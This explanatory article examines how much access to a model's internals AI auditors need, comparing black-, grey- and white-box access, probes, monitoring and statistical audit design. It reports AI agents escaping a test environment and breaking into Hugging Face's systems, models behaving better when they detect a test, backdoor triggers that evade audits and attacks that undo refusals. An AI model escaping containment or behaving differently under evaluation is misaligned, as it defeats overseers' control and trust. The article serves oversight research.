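# How Much Access to a Model's Internal Representations AI Oversight Should Require

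## What auditors can see inside a model, and how access varies

An AI audit is a structured examination of an AI system, or of the company that develops it, to establish whether the system is safe, fair or lawful, or whether the company's claims about it are true. Auditors may work for the developer, a government or an independent organisation, and what they can conclude depends on what the developer lets them examine. Some can only type in questions and read the answers, as any customer does. Others can inspect and even alter the numbers inside the system that turn a question into an answer.

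People disagree about how much of this internal access oversight should require. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) observes that auditors ask for more access, while companies resist in order to protect trade secrets and private data. Some researchers would make deep access a condition of any rigorous audit. Others would guarantee every auditor the ability to query a system but require reasons for any further access. Most arguments for limiting access aim to protect users and companies, though a few aim to protect the AI system itself. All of these positions concern the same few objects inside a model.

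### From a question to an answer

To answer "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, has to connect Dallas to Austin through Texas. Texas appears in neither the question nor a one-word answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used a version of this question to trace the intermediate step inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from the AI company Anthropic.

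The software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports a list of 128,000 tokens and an average of 3.94 characters per token in English. The Dallas question comes to roughly ten tokens. Each token then becomes a list of numbers. An auditor with black-box access, who can only send inputs and read outputs, sees the question and the answer but nothing in between.

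The numbers pass through a stack of layers. At each token's position the model keeps one running list, and every layer adds something to it. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) sets out the arithmetic, which in words is:

state after this layer = state after the previous layer + attention update + feed-forward update

The attention update brings in information from other positions in the text, so "Dallas" and "capital" can both affect the position where the answer will begin. The feed-forward update works on one position at a time. These running lists and the other intermediate numbers that each layer computes are the model's activations. They depend on the input, so a question about Chicago would produce different ones. Some patterns in the activations, such as one that appears whenever Texas is relevant, carry information about the input, the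 task or the world. Researchers call these patterns internal representations.

An auditor with white-box access can read all of a model's activations, change some of them while the model is running, and see how this affects the answer. Grey-box access gives a limited view, perhaps the activations of a single layer.

Auditors can't interpret several thousand unlabelled numbers just by looking at them, so they need tools. A common one is the probe, a small model that learns to predict some property from another model's outputs or activations. To build a probe for Texas, an auditor would run many questions through the model, some involving Texas and some not, and record the activations at a chosen layer. The auditor would label each recording by whether the question involved Texas, then train the probe on some of the recordings and test it on the rest. A probe that passes the test shows that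 the information is present at that layer, but not that the model uses it.

Probes do not require internal access. Goyal and colleagues define a probe as a function that estimates the property in question from whatever information the auditor can obtain, so an auditor can train one probe on a model's replies alone and another on its activations, and compare them. The probes in their study of lie detection had between 1,200 and 30,000 parameters, while the language models they examined had between 24 billion and 72 billion.

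After the last layer, the model converts the final list of numbers into one raw score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are the logits. A standard formula called softmax turns them into probabilities:

probability of a token = exp(its logit) ÷ sum of exp(logit) over all tokens

The software then draws one token from this distribution (*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, 2024), adds it to the text and repeats the process for the next token. The first token drawn may be "Austin", the correct answer.

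A black-box auditor sees only the token that the software drew. A grey-box auditor who receives logits or probabilities also sees how likely "Houston" was. The black-box auditor can narrow this gap by repeating the query, but if the model gives a particular wrong token a probability of one in a thousand, it will take a thousand queries on average to see it once. The grey-box auditor can read that probability after a single run. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) give much the same reason for supplying evaluators with these numbers in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*.

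The model computes everything described so far anew for each question, but its weights stay the same. Weights are the numbers, about 70 billion in a mid-sized Llama model, that are set during training and determine how the model turns any input into an output. Gradients measure how sensitive a result is to small changes in these weights or in the input. The gradient of the score for "Austin", for instance, shows how much that score would rise or fall if each weight, or each number in the input, changed slightly. Developers use gradients to train models. Auditors can use them to search for inputs that defeat a safeguard, while auditors without them have to search by trial and error.

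*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines white-box access as access to a model's weights, activations and gradients, along with the ability to fine-tune the model, or train it further on data the auditor chooses. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that the model does not show in ordinary use. The paper also describes a "de facto white-box" arrangement, in which auditors can run any analysis they like on the model but cannot copy its weights. This is one form of structured access, in which auditors can analyse a model without being given a copy of it.

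An auditor with all of a model's weights may still be unable to tell where the model learned that Austin is the capital of Texas, or whether the developer has already tested it on this question. Finding out requires outside-the-box access, Casper and colleagues' term for access to material about the system's development and deployment, such as source code, documentation, training data and internal test results. The quality of this access varies widely, from a short public summary of a model to the complete records of its training. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) extend the idea to the whole company and propose that auditors read incident reports and decision logs and interview staff.

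### Chain of thought, and where authors draw the lines

Many models generate intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. For the Dallas question, this might read "Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin." The model produces this text token by token, as it does the answer, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. The chain of thought is still text when the developer hides it from users, so an auditor who reads it has not looked at an internal state.

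*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) points out that a chain of thought and the activations at any one layer are both incomplete representations of the reasoning behind an answer. Both may also contain information that training discourages in the final output, such as signs of an intention to misbehave.

Some newer designs remove the readable text. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) describes models that carry out the intermediate steps in a small number of continuous internal states, which is more efficient but leaves no sentence about Texas to read. An auditor would have to probe those states or translate them back into words.

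Authors disagree about which kind of access includes chain of thought and several other items. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), which covers investigations after something has gone wrong, differs most from the rest. It defines a grey-box investigator as one who has the records of a deployed system, such as its logs and standing instructions, but cannot see any model internals.

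| Item | Casper and colleagues | Charnock and colleagues | Brundage and colleagues | Dehghantanha and Homayoun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw chain of thought | – | Black-box | Grey-box | – |
| Fine-tuning on the auditor's own data | White-box | Grey-box | Outside-the-box | – |
| Training data | Outside-the-box | A separate category, "model information" | Outside-the-box | White-box |
| Logs of the deployed system | – | – | Outside-the-box | Grey-box |

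The table slightly simplifies the access categories. The glossary in *Frontier AI Auditing* counts training data as part of white-box access, while an appendix to the same paper counts it as outside-the-box access. Charnock and colleagues move fine-tuning up to white-box access when the evaluator can also redefine the training objective.

Papers disagree even on how to classify access to output scores. *Adapting in the Dark* (2026) treats probabilities as black-box information because commercial services provide them, and only raw logits as grey-box. *Diff Mining* (2026) calls a method grey-box if it needs the model's next-token scores, even though it doesn't use the model's internals, and adds that some services return the top few scores to any customer who requests them.

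So "a grey-box audit" may mean that somebody read the model's written reasoning, its activations, or a company's server logs. To know what an audit could have found, a reader needs a list of what the auditors received. Casper and colleagues similarly conclude that one cannot properly interpret an audit's results without knowing the access and methods behind them.

### How much data the internals contain

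A record of the activations is also far larger than the text. The Llama 3 model with 70 billion weights has 80 layers, and the running list at each position contains 8,192 numbers. Recording that list once per layer gives 80 × 8,192 = 655,360 numbers for a single token. At 16 bits, or two bytes, per number, that is about 1.3 megabytes per token, or 1.3 gigabytes for a passage of 1,000 tokens. At 3.94 characters per token, the passage itself takes up about four kilobytes, so the activations are more than 300,000 times as large.

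This is a low estimate, because it leaves out the numbers that each layer computes on the way to its update. In this model, the feed-forward part of each layer computes an inner list of 28,672 numbers, and storing these lists would add 4.6 megabytes per token. The weights, at two bytes each, occupy about 140 gigabytes, but an auditor needs them only once. Even without the inner lists, the activations for about 107,000 tokens, the length of a short novel, would take up as much space as the weights.

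Activations exist only briefly while a model runs, and operators rarely save them, as Dehghantanha and Homayoun note in ranking the evidence that an investigator should collect first. Someone who has the weights and the exact input can in principle recompute them, but the developer may have updated the model since, or the answer may have depended on retrieved documents that have since changed.

### Depth, coverage and recipients

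The terms black-box, grey-box and white-box describe the depth of access, or how far into the model an auditor can reach. Access also varies independently in its coverage and its recipients. Coverage is how much of the model's use an audit examines, including how many conversations, which versions and over what period. Recipients are the people who get the information. An offer of "complete access" means little until it is clear which of these would be complete. Complete depth would include every weight, activation and gradient. Complete coverage would include every conversation with every version of the model, though auditors might only read the text. If access were complete in terms of recipients, the information would be public.

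The three can differ widely when a model's weights are published. Anyone can download the model and examine all of its internals, so depth is complete and recipients are unlimited. But someone who downloads it learns nothing about what other people do with their copies.

A one-week white-box audit offers depth but little coverage. The auditors can examine the model's internals in detail, but they see its behaviour only on the inputs they have time to try, and only in the version they receive. Short audits are common. Charnock and colleagues report that two outside evaluators, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and for this reason treat time as a separate aspect of access. Continuous monitoring by a developer may offer coverage but little depth. Automated filters can scan the text of every conversation for months without examining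 the model's activations, and the developer may never share the findings outside the company. Brundage and colleagues want occasional deep assessments of things that change slowly, such as a company's governance, and constant automated checks on things that change quickly, such as the deployed system's behaviour.

Working on a company's premises does not guarantee auditors deep or broad access. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Goyal and colleagues, in the only external investigation, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices working on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

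An auditor's level of access tends to depend on the institution it belongs to. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) sets out a scheme in which a company's own teams typically have white-box access and trusted outside auditors have grey-box access. Regulators have one or the other, while academics, campaigners and ordinary users have black-box access. Individual cases can differ. In a hypothetical case from Dehghantanha and Homayoun, an automated financial adviser starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm that deployed it has the logs and the company that built the model has the weights, but the regulator sees only inputs and outputs unless the others cooperate. Access to an audit's conclusions can also vary, since a board of directors may read the full report while the public sees a summary.

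The most extensive possible arrangement is universal visibility, which means recording or reading all of a system's internal states all the time, whether or not an audit is under way. It is complete in depth and coverage but doesn't specify the recipients. Recording takes far more storage than reading. If people held a million conversations of 1,000 tokens each day with the 70-billion-weight Llama model, recording them would produce 1.3 petabytes of activations daily by the low estimate above. At that rate, the storage system that Meta used to train Llama 3, which held 240 petabytes on 7,500 servers, would fill up in about six months. A probe that reads the activations as they arise, keeps one score per conversation and discards the rest would need almost no storage, but it could find only what its makers trained it to find.

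Access is proportionate if it lets auditors answer the question their audit poses, goes no further than that question requires, and has benefits that outweigh its drawbacks. Suppose auditors want to know whether a lending model gives two groups of applicants different scores on average. They can measure that difference in outputs with enough queries, so the second condition counts against asking for activations. If they want to know whether a chatbot internally represents the correct answer while giving a false one, outputs are only indirect evidence, and the auditors have a reason to look inside. They could still use their own test questions, which would expose no customer's conversation, and keep the raw activations to themselves.

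## The case for requiring access to internals

Casper and colleagues made the first full case for internal access in 2024. They argue that auditors who can only query a model cannot audit it rigorously, even if its users will only ever query it too. When they wrote, as far as the public knew, outside auditors of the most advanced models had only been able to query them, sometimes guided by a short summary of the model. While lobbying the European Union in 2021, Google had claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, and gave input/output auditing as an example. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

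Any test covers only a small number of inputs, so rare failures can go unnoticed. Outputs also do not show why a model behaved well, and a developer who controls the interface controls what evidence auditors see. Each of these problems is a reason to give auditors more than ordinary query access, but they do not always need access to internals.

### Few inputs and rare failures

A model with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens has about 10⁵¹ possible ten-token inputs. Auditors have to choose the ones that seem relevant, and their results depend on the choice. Most of the rest are gibberish, but some gibberish inputs defeat a model's safeguards, and a person is unlikely to think of those.

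A clean test result therefore does not guarantee that a model will behave well on untested inputs. Access to internals helps only if it leads auditors to better inputs or lets them generalise from tested inputs to untested ones, because activations also depend on the input and auditors still have to choose which inputs to run.

The difficulty with rare failures can be put in numbers. If a failure occurs on a fraction ε of the inputs that auditors draw at random, the chance that m independent tests all miss it is (1 − ε)ᵐ. To keep that chance below η, they need about

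number of tests = ln(1/η) ÷ ε

Testers would need to try about three million inputs to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in a million. A service that answers 100 million similar queries a day would produce that failure about 100 times daily.

This assumes that auditors and users draw on the same inputs. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, a single-author preprint, considers models whose failures are rare in testing but common in use. One example is a self-driving car whose developer tests it on data with very little snow, and whose owner drives only in a snowy region. If δ is the share of real-world inputs that set off the failure, and L is how much worse the outcome is when they do, then

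average error in the estimated risk ≥ (δL ÷ 4) × (1 − ε)ᵐ

Suppose snow appears in one test drive in 100,000 and in half of the owner's drives, and that the car either always fails in snow or never does. After 10,000 tests, the right-hand side is about 0.11, so however the auditors turn their results into an estimate, it will be wrong by at least 11 percentage points on average for at least one version of the car.

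The simplest remedy is to test the car in snow. To do that, auditors need to know where people will drive it, which is outside-the-box information, and then they need more tests of the right kind. Srivastava also gives a result for white-box auditors who have a probe that detects when the model has entered its failing mode. A sufficient sample for them is

number of samples = 18 ÷ (q² × t²) × ln(12/η)

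where t is the error they will tolerate, η is the chance of exceeding it, and q is the probe's sensitivity plus its specificity, minus one. For a probe that is right 90% of the time on both kinds of input, a tolerance of five percentage points and a 5% chance of exceeding it, the formula gives about 62,000 samples from real use and as many from testing.

But these auditors have samples of real use, which the black-box auditors did not. If black-box auditors also had them and could score the harm in each output, they could average the scores. By the same inequality that Srivastava uses, about 740 samples would be enough. The advantage comes from seeing how people use the system, which does not require access to internals. A probe would help where the output does not reveal the harm, such as when a chatbot gives a false answer that the auditors cannot check.

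More queries do not always help. Srivastava also describes a model whose harmful behaviour is triggered through a mathematical function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Anyone with the secret key can set off the behaviour, but auditors without it could not find the trigger in any feasible number of queries. However, the paper's comparison suggests that such models would also escape two methods that look inside a model, searching its activations for clusters and searching its weights for signs of tampering. Srivastava built these worst cases for the proofs and does not claim that typical trained models behave this way.

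For less exotic failures, auditors may be able to make better use of the queries they have. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) describes a method that requires no activations or weights and is based on the probability that each test query will produce a given behaviour. A model that handles a query well on one attempt may still fail on it once in 10,000, and auditors can estimate this probability by repeating the query or, in some cases, by reading the output probabilities. The paper found that the highest of these probabilities grows predictably as the number of queries increases, so a set of 1,000 queries can support a forecast for a deployment with 100,000. The forecasts are imperfect and can be sensitive to the choice of test set, and presumably they would reveal little about failures triggered by a subject that the test set leaves out.

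### Why a model behaved well

A model can pass a test for the wrong reasons. Casper and colleagues point out that a system may satisfy a simple statistical test for discrimination even though its underlying reasoning is biased. Asking the model to explain its decisions is not a reliable check, because language models' explanations often don't match how they reached those decisions.

The reasons for a model's behaviour matter because they help predict what it will do with inputs nobody has tried. A chatbot that refuses to help with fraud because it recognises fraud will probably refuse a reworded request, while one that reacts only to the word "fraud" may not. Auditors can often tell the two apart by rewording the request themselves, which requires only more queries.

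Rewording is less useful if the model behaves well because it has detected a test, since the new questions may also look like a test. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research raised this concern about the low rates of deception it found in Claude Sonnet 4.5. If a system behaves differently under audit, black-box audits also lose a strength that *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) credits them with, which is that their results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice. This problem supports internal access more directly than any other point in the argument, because internals could provide evidence that further queries cannot. Auditors could look for a pattern in the activations that appears during tests, suppress it, and see whether the model still behaves well.

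Casper and colleagues use sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, as an example of how auditors could use activations. Suppose auditors worry that a chatbot will give different answers to people who mention that they are conservative or liberal. With black-box access, they can collect answers to both groups and look for pandering. With white-box access, they can train a probe to predict from the activations whether the user is conservative or liberal. If no probe can do this, they have stronger evidence that the model will not pander in this way, because it cannot adapt its answers to a user's politics without representing them internally.

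The logic is sound, but the test will rarely give such a clear result. A capable model that reads "I'm a conservative" almost certainly represents that information, if only to answer later questions about what the user said. Finding it with a probe would not show that it affects the model's answers, and failing to find it might just mean the probe was poor.

To find out whether the model uses the information, auditors have to change the activations and observe the effect. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) list several ways to do this in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*. In concept erasure, auditors remove a feature such as gender or political leaning from the model's internal representation and check whether the output changes. With steering vectors, they add a pattern that pushes the model towards a trait such as caution and measure the effect. For the chatbot, they could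 erase its representation of the user's politics and check whether the two groups still got different answers.

Many of these methods require less than full access. Tlaie and Farrell class both as grey-box and note that auditors can do a good deal with information about individual layers. They describe black-box auditing as mostly asking a machine whether it is safe, which is not quite fair. Black-box auditors can also watch what a model does under pressure, and they themselves list red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke a system into misbehaving, as a black-box technique.

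Casper and colleagues acknowledge that methods for reading internals are imperfect. When they wrote, researchers could not yet understand in detail how the most advanced models worked. The methods could therefore provide an additional kind of evidence, but the much stronger assurance that would come from thoroughly understanding a model's computations depended on further research.

### Control of the evidence

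When auditors test a model through the developer's interface, the developer decides which version they see, how many queries they can send and which safety filters are on. If a dangerous request fails, the auditors may not know whether the model refused it, a filter blocked it or the model was unable to help. Casper and colleagues add that a developer who knows the test questions can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

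Auditors therefore have a reason to keep their tests secret, but secrecy can limit how much a developer can help them. After METR, an organisation that tests models for dangerous capabilities, evaluated one of Anthropic's models, Anthropic said it could have helped METR find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about METR's approach. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) calls this kind of situation a mutual privacy problem, in which the developer and the evaluator each need something the other would rather keep private.

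When auditors read activations through the developer's own interface, the developer still chooses which model produces them and can see what the auditors run. The same is true of the "de facto white-box" arrangement that Casper and colleagues propose, in which the weights stay on the developer's servers. Auditors who distrust the developer need a way to verify that they are testing the model the public will use, and perhaps a way to run tests that the developer cannot read. Giving them the weights to run on their own computers would keep the tests private, but it would not necessarily let them verify the model, and it is more than Casper and colleagues' paper asks for.

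Other problems have simpler solutions. Auditors need permission to turn off a model's filters so they can test the model on its own. They can also ask for a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests, to find out what the model can do when it doesn't refuse. Charnock and colleagues treat both as black-box access because the auditors still see only inputs and outputs.

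Company records come from the developer too, but Casper and colleagues argue that requiring them makes developers take more responsibility for the decisions they document, particularly if a regulator can impose penalties. Internal test reports can also show how the company responded when it found a problem, which neither queries nor activations would reveal.

### What each permission allows

Gradients allow auditors to search for failures systematically. With an image classifier, an algorithm can follow the gradient and adjust the whole image step by step until the classifier makes a mistake. Text is harder because there is nothing halfway between two tokens, so an algorithm cannot follow the gradient directly. It can still use the gradient to suggest which tokens to replace and then try the replacements.

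Auditors without access to a model's gradients can estimate them from the results of many queries, which is inefficient, or develop an attack on a model with public weights and try it on the one they are auditing. Casper and colleagues report that the second approach had produced several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, then among the leading models. They take this as evidence that white-box methods are powerful, but it also shows that black-box auditors can sometimes benefit from these methods by using them on another model.

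The paper also concedes that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive, and that some of the most effective ones are prompts written by hand. Its better argument is that the methods find different attacks. Black-box searches often produce prompts in ordinary language, while gradient-based searches are good at finding strings that look meaningless to a person. An auditor who used only one method would probably miss failures that the other would catch.

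Access to weights and activations also lets auditors run latent-space attacks, in which they alter the model's internal state directly instead of looking for an input that causes a failure. Small continuous changes to this state are possible even for a language model. A successful attack does not prove a real danger, because there may be no input that would put the model in that state. It is more informative if the model keeps behaving well under a thorough attack, because the auditors have then tested a wider range of conditions than they could easily produce with inputs alone.

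Auditors can fine-tune a model to find abilities that its refusals hide. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which researchers almost entirely undid this training by fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples. The results of such a test are most relevant if other people will be able to fine-tune the model, which could happen if the developer publishes the weights or sells fine-tuning as a service, or if the weights leak.

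This is weaker support for access to internals than it may appear, because auditors can fine-tune a model without seeing its weights or activations. OpenAI, for example, was already selling fine-tuning of GPT-3.5 to its customers. Auditors can also answer many of the same questions by testing a helpful-only version, although they then rely on the developer to supply one that performs as well as possible. If auditors fine-tune a model on a large amount of specialist material, they may end up measuring what they have just taught it.

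Training records help auditors decide where to look. If the people who rated the model's answers during training came from an unrepresentative group, auditors can test for that group's biases. With the results of the company's internal tests, they can concentrate on what those tests left out. They can search the training data to check whether a model performed well on a test because it had already seen the questions. They can also find problems in the data that no one had thought to look for, as researchers did when they found hateful and child-abuse material in widely used public datasets.

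Having the developer's code and settings can save auditors a great deal of time. Casper and colleagues note that developers may spend weeks or months working out how to fine-tune a model properly, and auditors who receive only the weights would have to repeat much of that work. This supports outside-the-box access, which a developer could grant without exposing the model's internals.

### What a thief would see

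Another argument for deep access is that someone might steal the model. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, collected public comments on AI accountability and discussed them in a March 2024 report. One commenter, identified only as ARC in NTIA's *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), wrote that auditors need the resources to "simulate the level of access that would be available to a malign actor" who had the model's stolen architecture and parameters.

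Someone who stole a model's weights could run the model without its filters, which are usually separate software, and train away its refusals. They could also use gradients to look for weaknesses and send as many queries as their computers could handle, without the developer noticing. An auditor who tests only the public version measures what customers could do with the model, and may badly underestimate the danger from a thief.

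This argument supports more of the white-box permissions than most of the other arguments do, including fine-tuning and gradients. Auditors would not need their own copy of the weights, because they only need to be able to do what a thief could do, and a suitable arrangement on the developer's servers might allow that. The argument also does not cover training data or company records, which a thief who took only the weights would not have. NTIA's *Facilitate Appropriate Access to AI Systems For Evaluation* (2024) says that evaluators will sometimes need documentation, data and code as well as models, but access to those needs a separate justification.

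The argument is stronger the more likely a theft is and the more harm the stolen model could do. A thief's abilities matter little for a model that screens loan applications. NTIA concludes that the access needed depends on the question, and that input and output data may be enough for a researcher looking for unlawful discrimination. The comparison with a thief matters much more for a model that could give substantial help with a cyberattack. It also implies that auditors need time and computing power, since a thief could work on the model for months and an audit may last a week.

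### How much access the argument supports

These arguments do not justify universal visibility. Casper and colleagues discuss structured evaluations of particular systems and do not propose continuously recording a model's internal states. In an appendix, they describe audits as a middle ground between keeping a system entirely secret, which prevents outside scrutiny, and publishing it, which allows the most scrutiny but can also spread proprietary information and enable misuse. Their table of techniques shows that auditors with de facto white-box access could use every white-box method the paper discusses.

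The paper's title is also stronger than its conclusion. According to the title, black-box access is insufficient for a rigorous audit. The conclusion is that white-box and outside-the-box access allow "substantially more scrutiny" and that audits should have more access when more scrutiny is desired. The evidence supports the conclusion well, but whether the title is right depends on what an audit is meant to establish. For some questions about outputs, a black-box audit can be rigorous enough.

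Casper and colleagues give two reasons not to leave access to negotiation. First, developers have strong incentives to limit it, because a thorough audit could expose poor performance or careless risk management and lead to legal liability. Second, if early audits are all black-box, regulators may adopt that as the standard. They also warn that a poor audit can be worse than none if it leads the public to trust a system that does not deserve it. The same risk applies to a white-box audit by people who lack the money, skill or independence to use the access. Casper and colleagues accept that deep access is necessary but not sufficient for a rigorous audit.

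The claim that black-box audits are insufficient is now common. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) repeats it, relying mainly on the 2024 paper and on later studies which suggest that this testing misses some risks. It says only that deeper access "may be necessary" to interpret a model's behaviour reliably, and adds that such access may raise security concerns for developers.

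Stephen Casper, the lead author in 2024, has since helped write a more graduated proposal. He still holds, with Charnock and colleagues, that white-box access enables the most accurate evaluations and that querying alone cannot efficiently cover the range of possible inputs. But they suggest that black-box access and minimal information might suit a minor update to an existing model or a new model that poses little systemic risk. They would consider white-box access where a model's capabilities have advanced sharply, where the decision to release it depends on the evaluation, or where technical safeguards can protect the developer's secrets.

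## The case for a black-box minimum, with reasons given for more

In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the computer scientists Sarah Cen and Rohan Alur argue that auditors should always be able to query the trained model with inputs of their own choice, but should have to show that the audit needs any further access. Cen and Alur agree with Casper and colleagues that wider access can make an audit more thorough, and they say that black-box access is not sufficient in every context. They disagree mostly about the default. Casper and colleagues don't want to leave deep access to negotiation, while Cen and Alur want a reason for it in each case. Cen, Fabrizio and colleagues, in *Auditing AI* (2023), had already argued that a demand for transparency should have a purpose, which should determine how much access auditors get.

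### Four things auditors could ask to see

Cen and Alur compare access to a system's training data, its training procedure, the untrained model and the trained model. Suppose auditors suspect that a hiring tool discriminates against women. The training data may show that the tool learned from very few female applicants, which is a reason for concern. But a developer can produce either a discriminatory or a non-discriminatory tool from the same data by making different choices in training, so strict rules about the data are easy to get around. The data is more useful for judging the developer's care in choosing where to get its records and how to clean them.

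The training procedure includes the developer's goals for the system. Around 2017, Facebook's News Feed ranking algorithm began giving an emoji reaction five times as much weight as a "like". The company's own data scientists found that posts which attracted the angry emoji were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxic content and low-quality news. Facebook did not detect the problem until 2019, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. Cen and Alur suggest that an earlier audit of the training procedure might have led the company to justify the weighting or drop it. That is plausible, but auditors would also have had to look at the posts the algorithm promoted to know what the weighting did to the feed. The procedure is also arguably a developer's most valuable secret, so giving auditors access to it is a serious risk for the developer.

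The untrained model is the system's design without its weights. It shows the system's inputs, its outputs and how its parts connect. When Twitter, now X, published the design of its recommendation algorithm in 2023, readers could see that half of a user's content came from accounts they followed and half from accounts they didn't. Auditors can check a design against a company's claims, but two models with the same design can behave very differently once trained. Cen and colleagues add that compulsory publication would threaten small companies more than large ones, because large companies could easily imitate a small rival's model.

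Auditors need the trained model to test the system that people will use. Cen and Alur compare black-box access to crash-testing a car, and access to the weights to crash-testing it and inspecting every component. Auditors who had the weights could run the same crash tests, so the comparison supports requiring access to the trained model but not making black-box access the minimum. Cen and Alur argue for black-box access as the minimum because of its practical advantages.

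### Why queries are the minimum

Auditors who see only outputs learn little about how the developer built the system, so the developer has less reason to refuse them access. This protection for trade secrets is incomplete. In *AI Auditing and the Access Question*, an earlier draft of the paper, Cen and Alur suggest that capping the number of queries might be appropriate, because someone with unlimited queries could in theory reconstruct the model.

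Queries also need not expose anyone's personal data, provided auditors can invent the inputs instead of using real ones. Cen and Alur's main example is New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in 2023. It forbids employers to use an automated hiring or promotion tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The city's rules require auditors to use historical data from real applicants, and allow invented test data only when there is too little historical data. An auditor could therefore handle thousands of people's job applications without looking inside the tool.

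Black-box tests are easier to standardise than tests of internals. Auditors can apply one test to many systems as long as the inputs and outputs have the same form, without redesigning it when a developer changes the architecture. Auditors also may not need much technical expertise. But standard tests worsen the problem Casper and colleagues raised, that developers may know the questions in advance.

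Software is also easy to query repeatedly. To audit a human hiring department in the same way, auditors would have to gather everyone involved, give them a stack of applications and watch them decide, and the staff could behave better than usual. Cen and Alur rule this out for software, but Apollo Research was concerned that Claude Sonnet 4.5 might also behave better during a test. Cen and Alur's list of problems for future work includes how to guarantee that audit evidence reflects the deployed system.

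### An audit as a hypothesis test

To work out when queries are enough, Cen and Alur treat an audit as a hypothesis test, a standard statistical procedure for choosing between two claims on limited evidence. They write the requirement as a function g of the system f, so that the system complies if g(f) is zero or less. For a hiring tool, the function might be

g(f) = |selection rate for men − selection rate for women| − permitted gap

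The null hypothesis is the claim that auditors presume to be true until the evidence is strong enough to reject it. If they presume that the tool complies, the two hypotheses are

H₀: g(f) ≤ 0 (the tool complies)
H₁: g(f) > 0 (the tool does not comply)

The evidence consists of the inputs and outputs, plus anything else the auditors have obtained. Auditors may wrongly reject a tool that complies (a false alarm) or clear one that doesn't (a missed violation). A test's statistical power is its chance of catching a violation if there is one. Auditors typically set the highest false-alarm rate they will accept and then look for the test with the most power. Neither error rate is well defined without assumptions about how the system produced the evidence, for example that the applicants in the test resemble future applicants.

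Suppose the law permits a gap of five percentage points, and the tool selects 50% of men and 40% of women. If auditors accept a 5% false-alarm rate, they need about 1,200 applicants of each sex for an 80% chance of detecting the violation, by the standard formula for comparing two rates. If the tool instead selects 44% of women, a gap just over the legal limit, they need about 31,000 of each.

The choice of null hypothesis determines who bears the burden of proof. Suppose the employer hands over only 100 records for each sex. If the auditors presume compliance, they have about an 18% chance of detecting the ten-point gap, so a noncompliant employer benefits from handing over as little as possible. Cen and Alur make this criticism of Local Law 144, which doesn't specify the period the records must cover or which hypothesis is the null.

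The auditors could instead presume that the tool breaks the law until the evidence shows otherwise. With 100 records for each sex, a fair tool that selects half of each group would then fail even if the sample rates were equal, because the margin of error is wider than the permitted gap. This would give the employer a reason to supply more records.

The city's rules also require enough historical data for the audit to be "statistically significant". Cen and Alur point out that auditors can reject a null hypothesis with statistical significance but cannot confirm one. If the null hypothesis is that the tool complies, and it does, more data will not produce the result the rules seem to require.

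The burden of proof also affects negotiations over access. If auditors have to prove a violation and can't do so with queries alone, the developer gains by refusing further access, whereas a developer that has to prove compliance has a reason to offer its logs or even its weights. A rule that makes auditors justify further access therefore favours developers much more when auditors must also prove a violation.

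### Which hypotheses need more access

Cen and Alur argue that once auditors have chosen their hypotheses and acceptable error rates, they can work out statistically what evidence they need. This suggests that auditors could justify a request for more than query access by stating those hypotheses and error rates and showing that queries alone cannot test the hypotheses within those rates. For Local Law 144, Cen and Alur see no clear need for more than queries and a realistic set of applicants, because the law is about selection rates.

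Querying a model cannot test every hypothesis. Much of US law considers intent when it assigns blame, and auditors need records and interviews to establish what a developer intended or whether it followed good practice. Selection rates also do not explain why a tool rejected a particular applicant, who may need that explanation to contest the decision. Cen and Alur add that checking whether a model has "unlearned" data may require more knowledge of the model than queries provide.

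Sometimes auditors lack evidence about people rather than the model. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) examines two measures of fairness. Statistical parity compares how often a system approves members of each group. Equal opportunity makes the same comparison only among those who should have been approved. To test a lender for equal opportunity, auditors must know which applicants would have repaid, and they cannot learn this from the lender's model. They also have fewer cases, which makes the test less powerful.

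Pitsiorlas and colleagues ran their audits with decisions alone, with probability scores, and with logits. Their procedure checks the evidence after each query and stops once the evidence is strong enough. In some settings, scores and logits substantially reduced the number of queries needed to test for statistical parity. They helped little when the gap between groups was close to the permitted limit, and they did not reliably speed up tests of equal opportunity.

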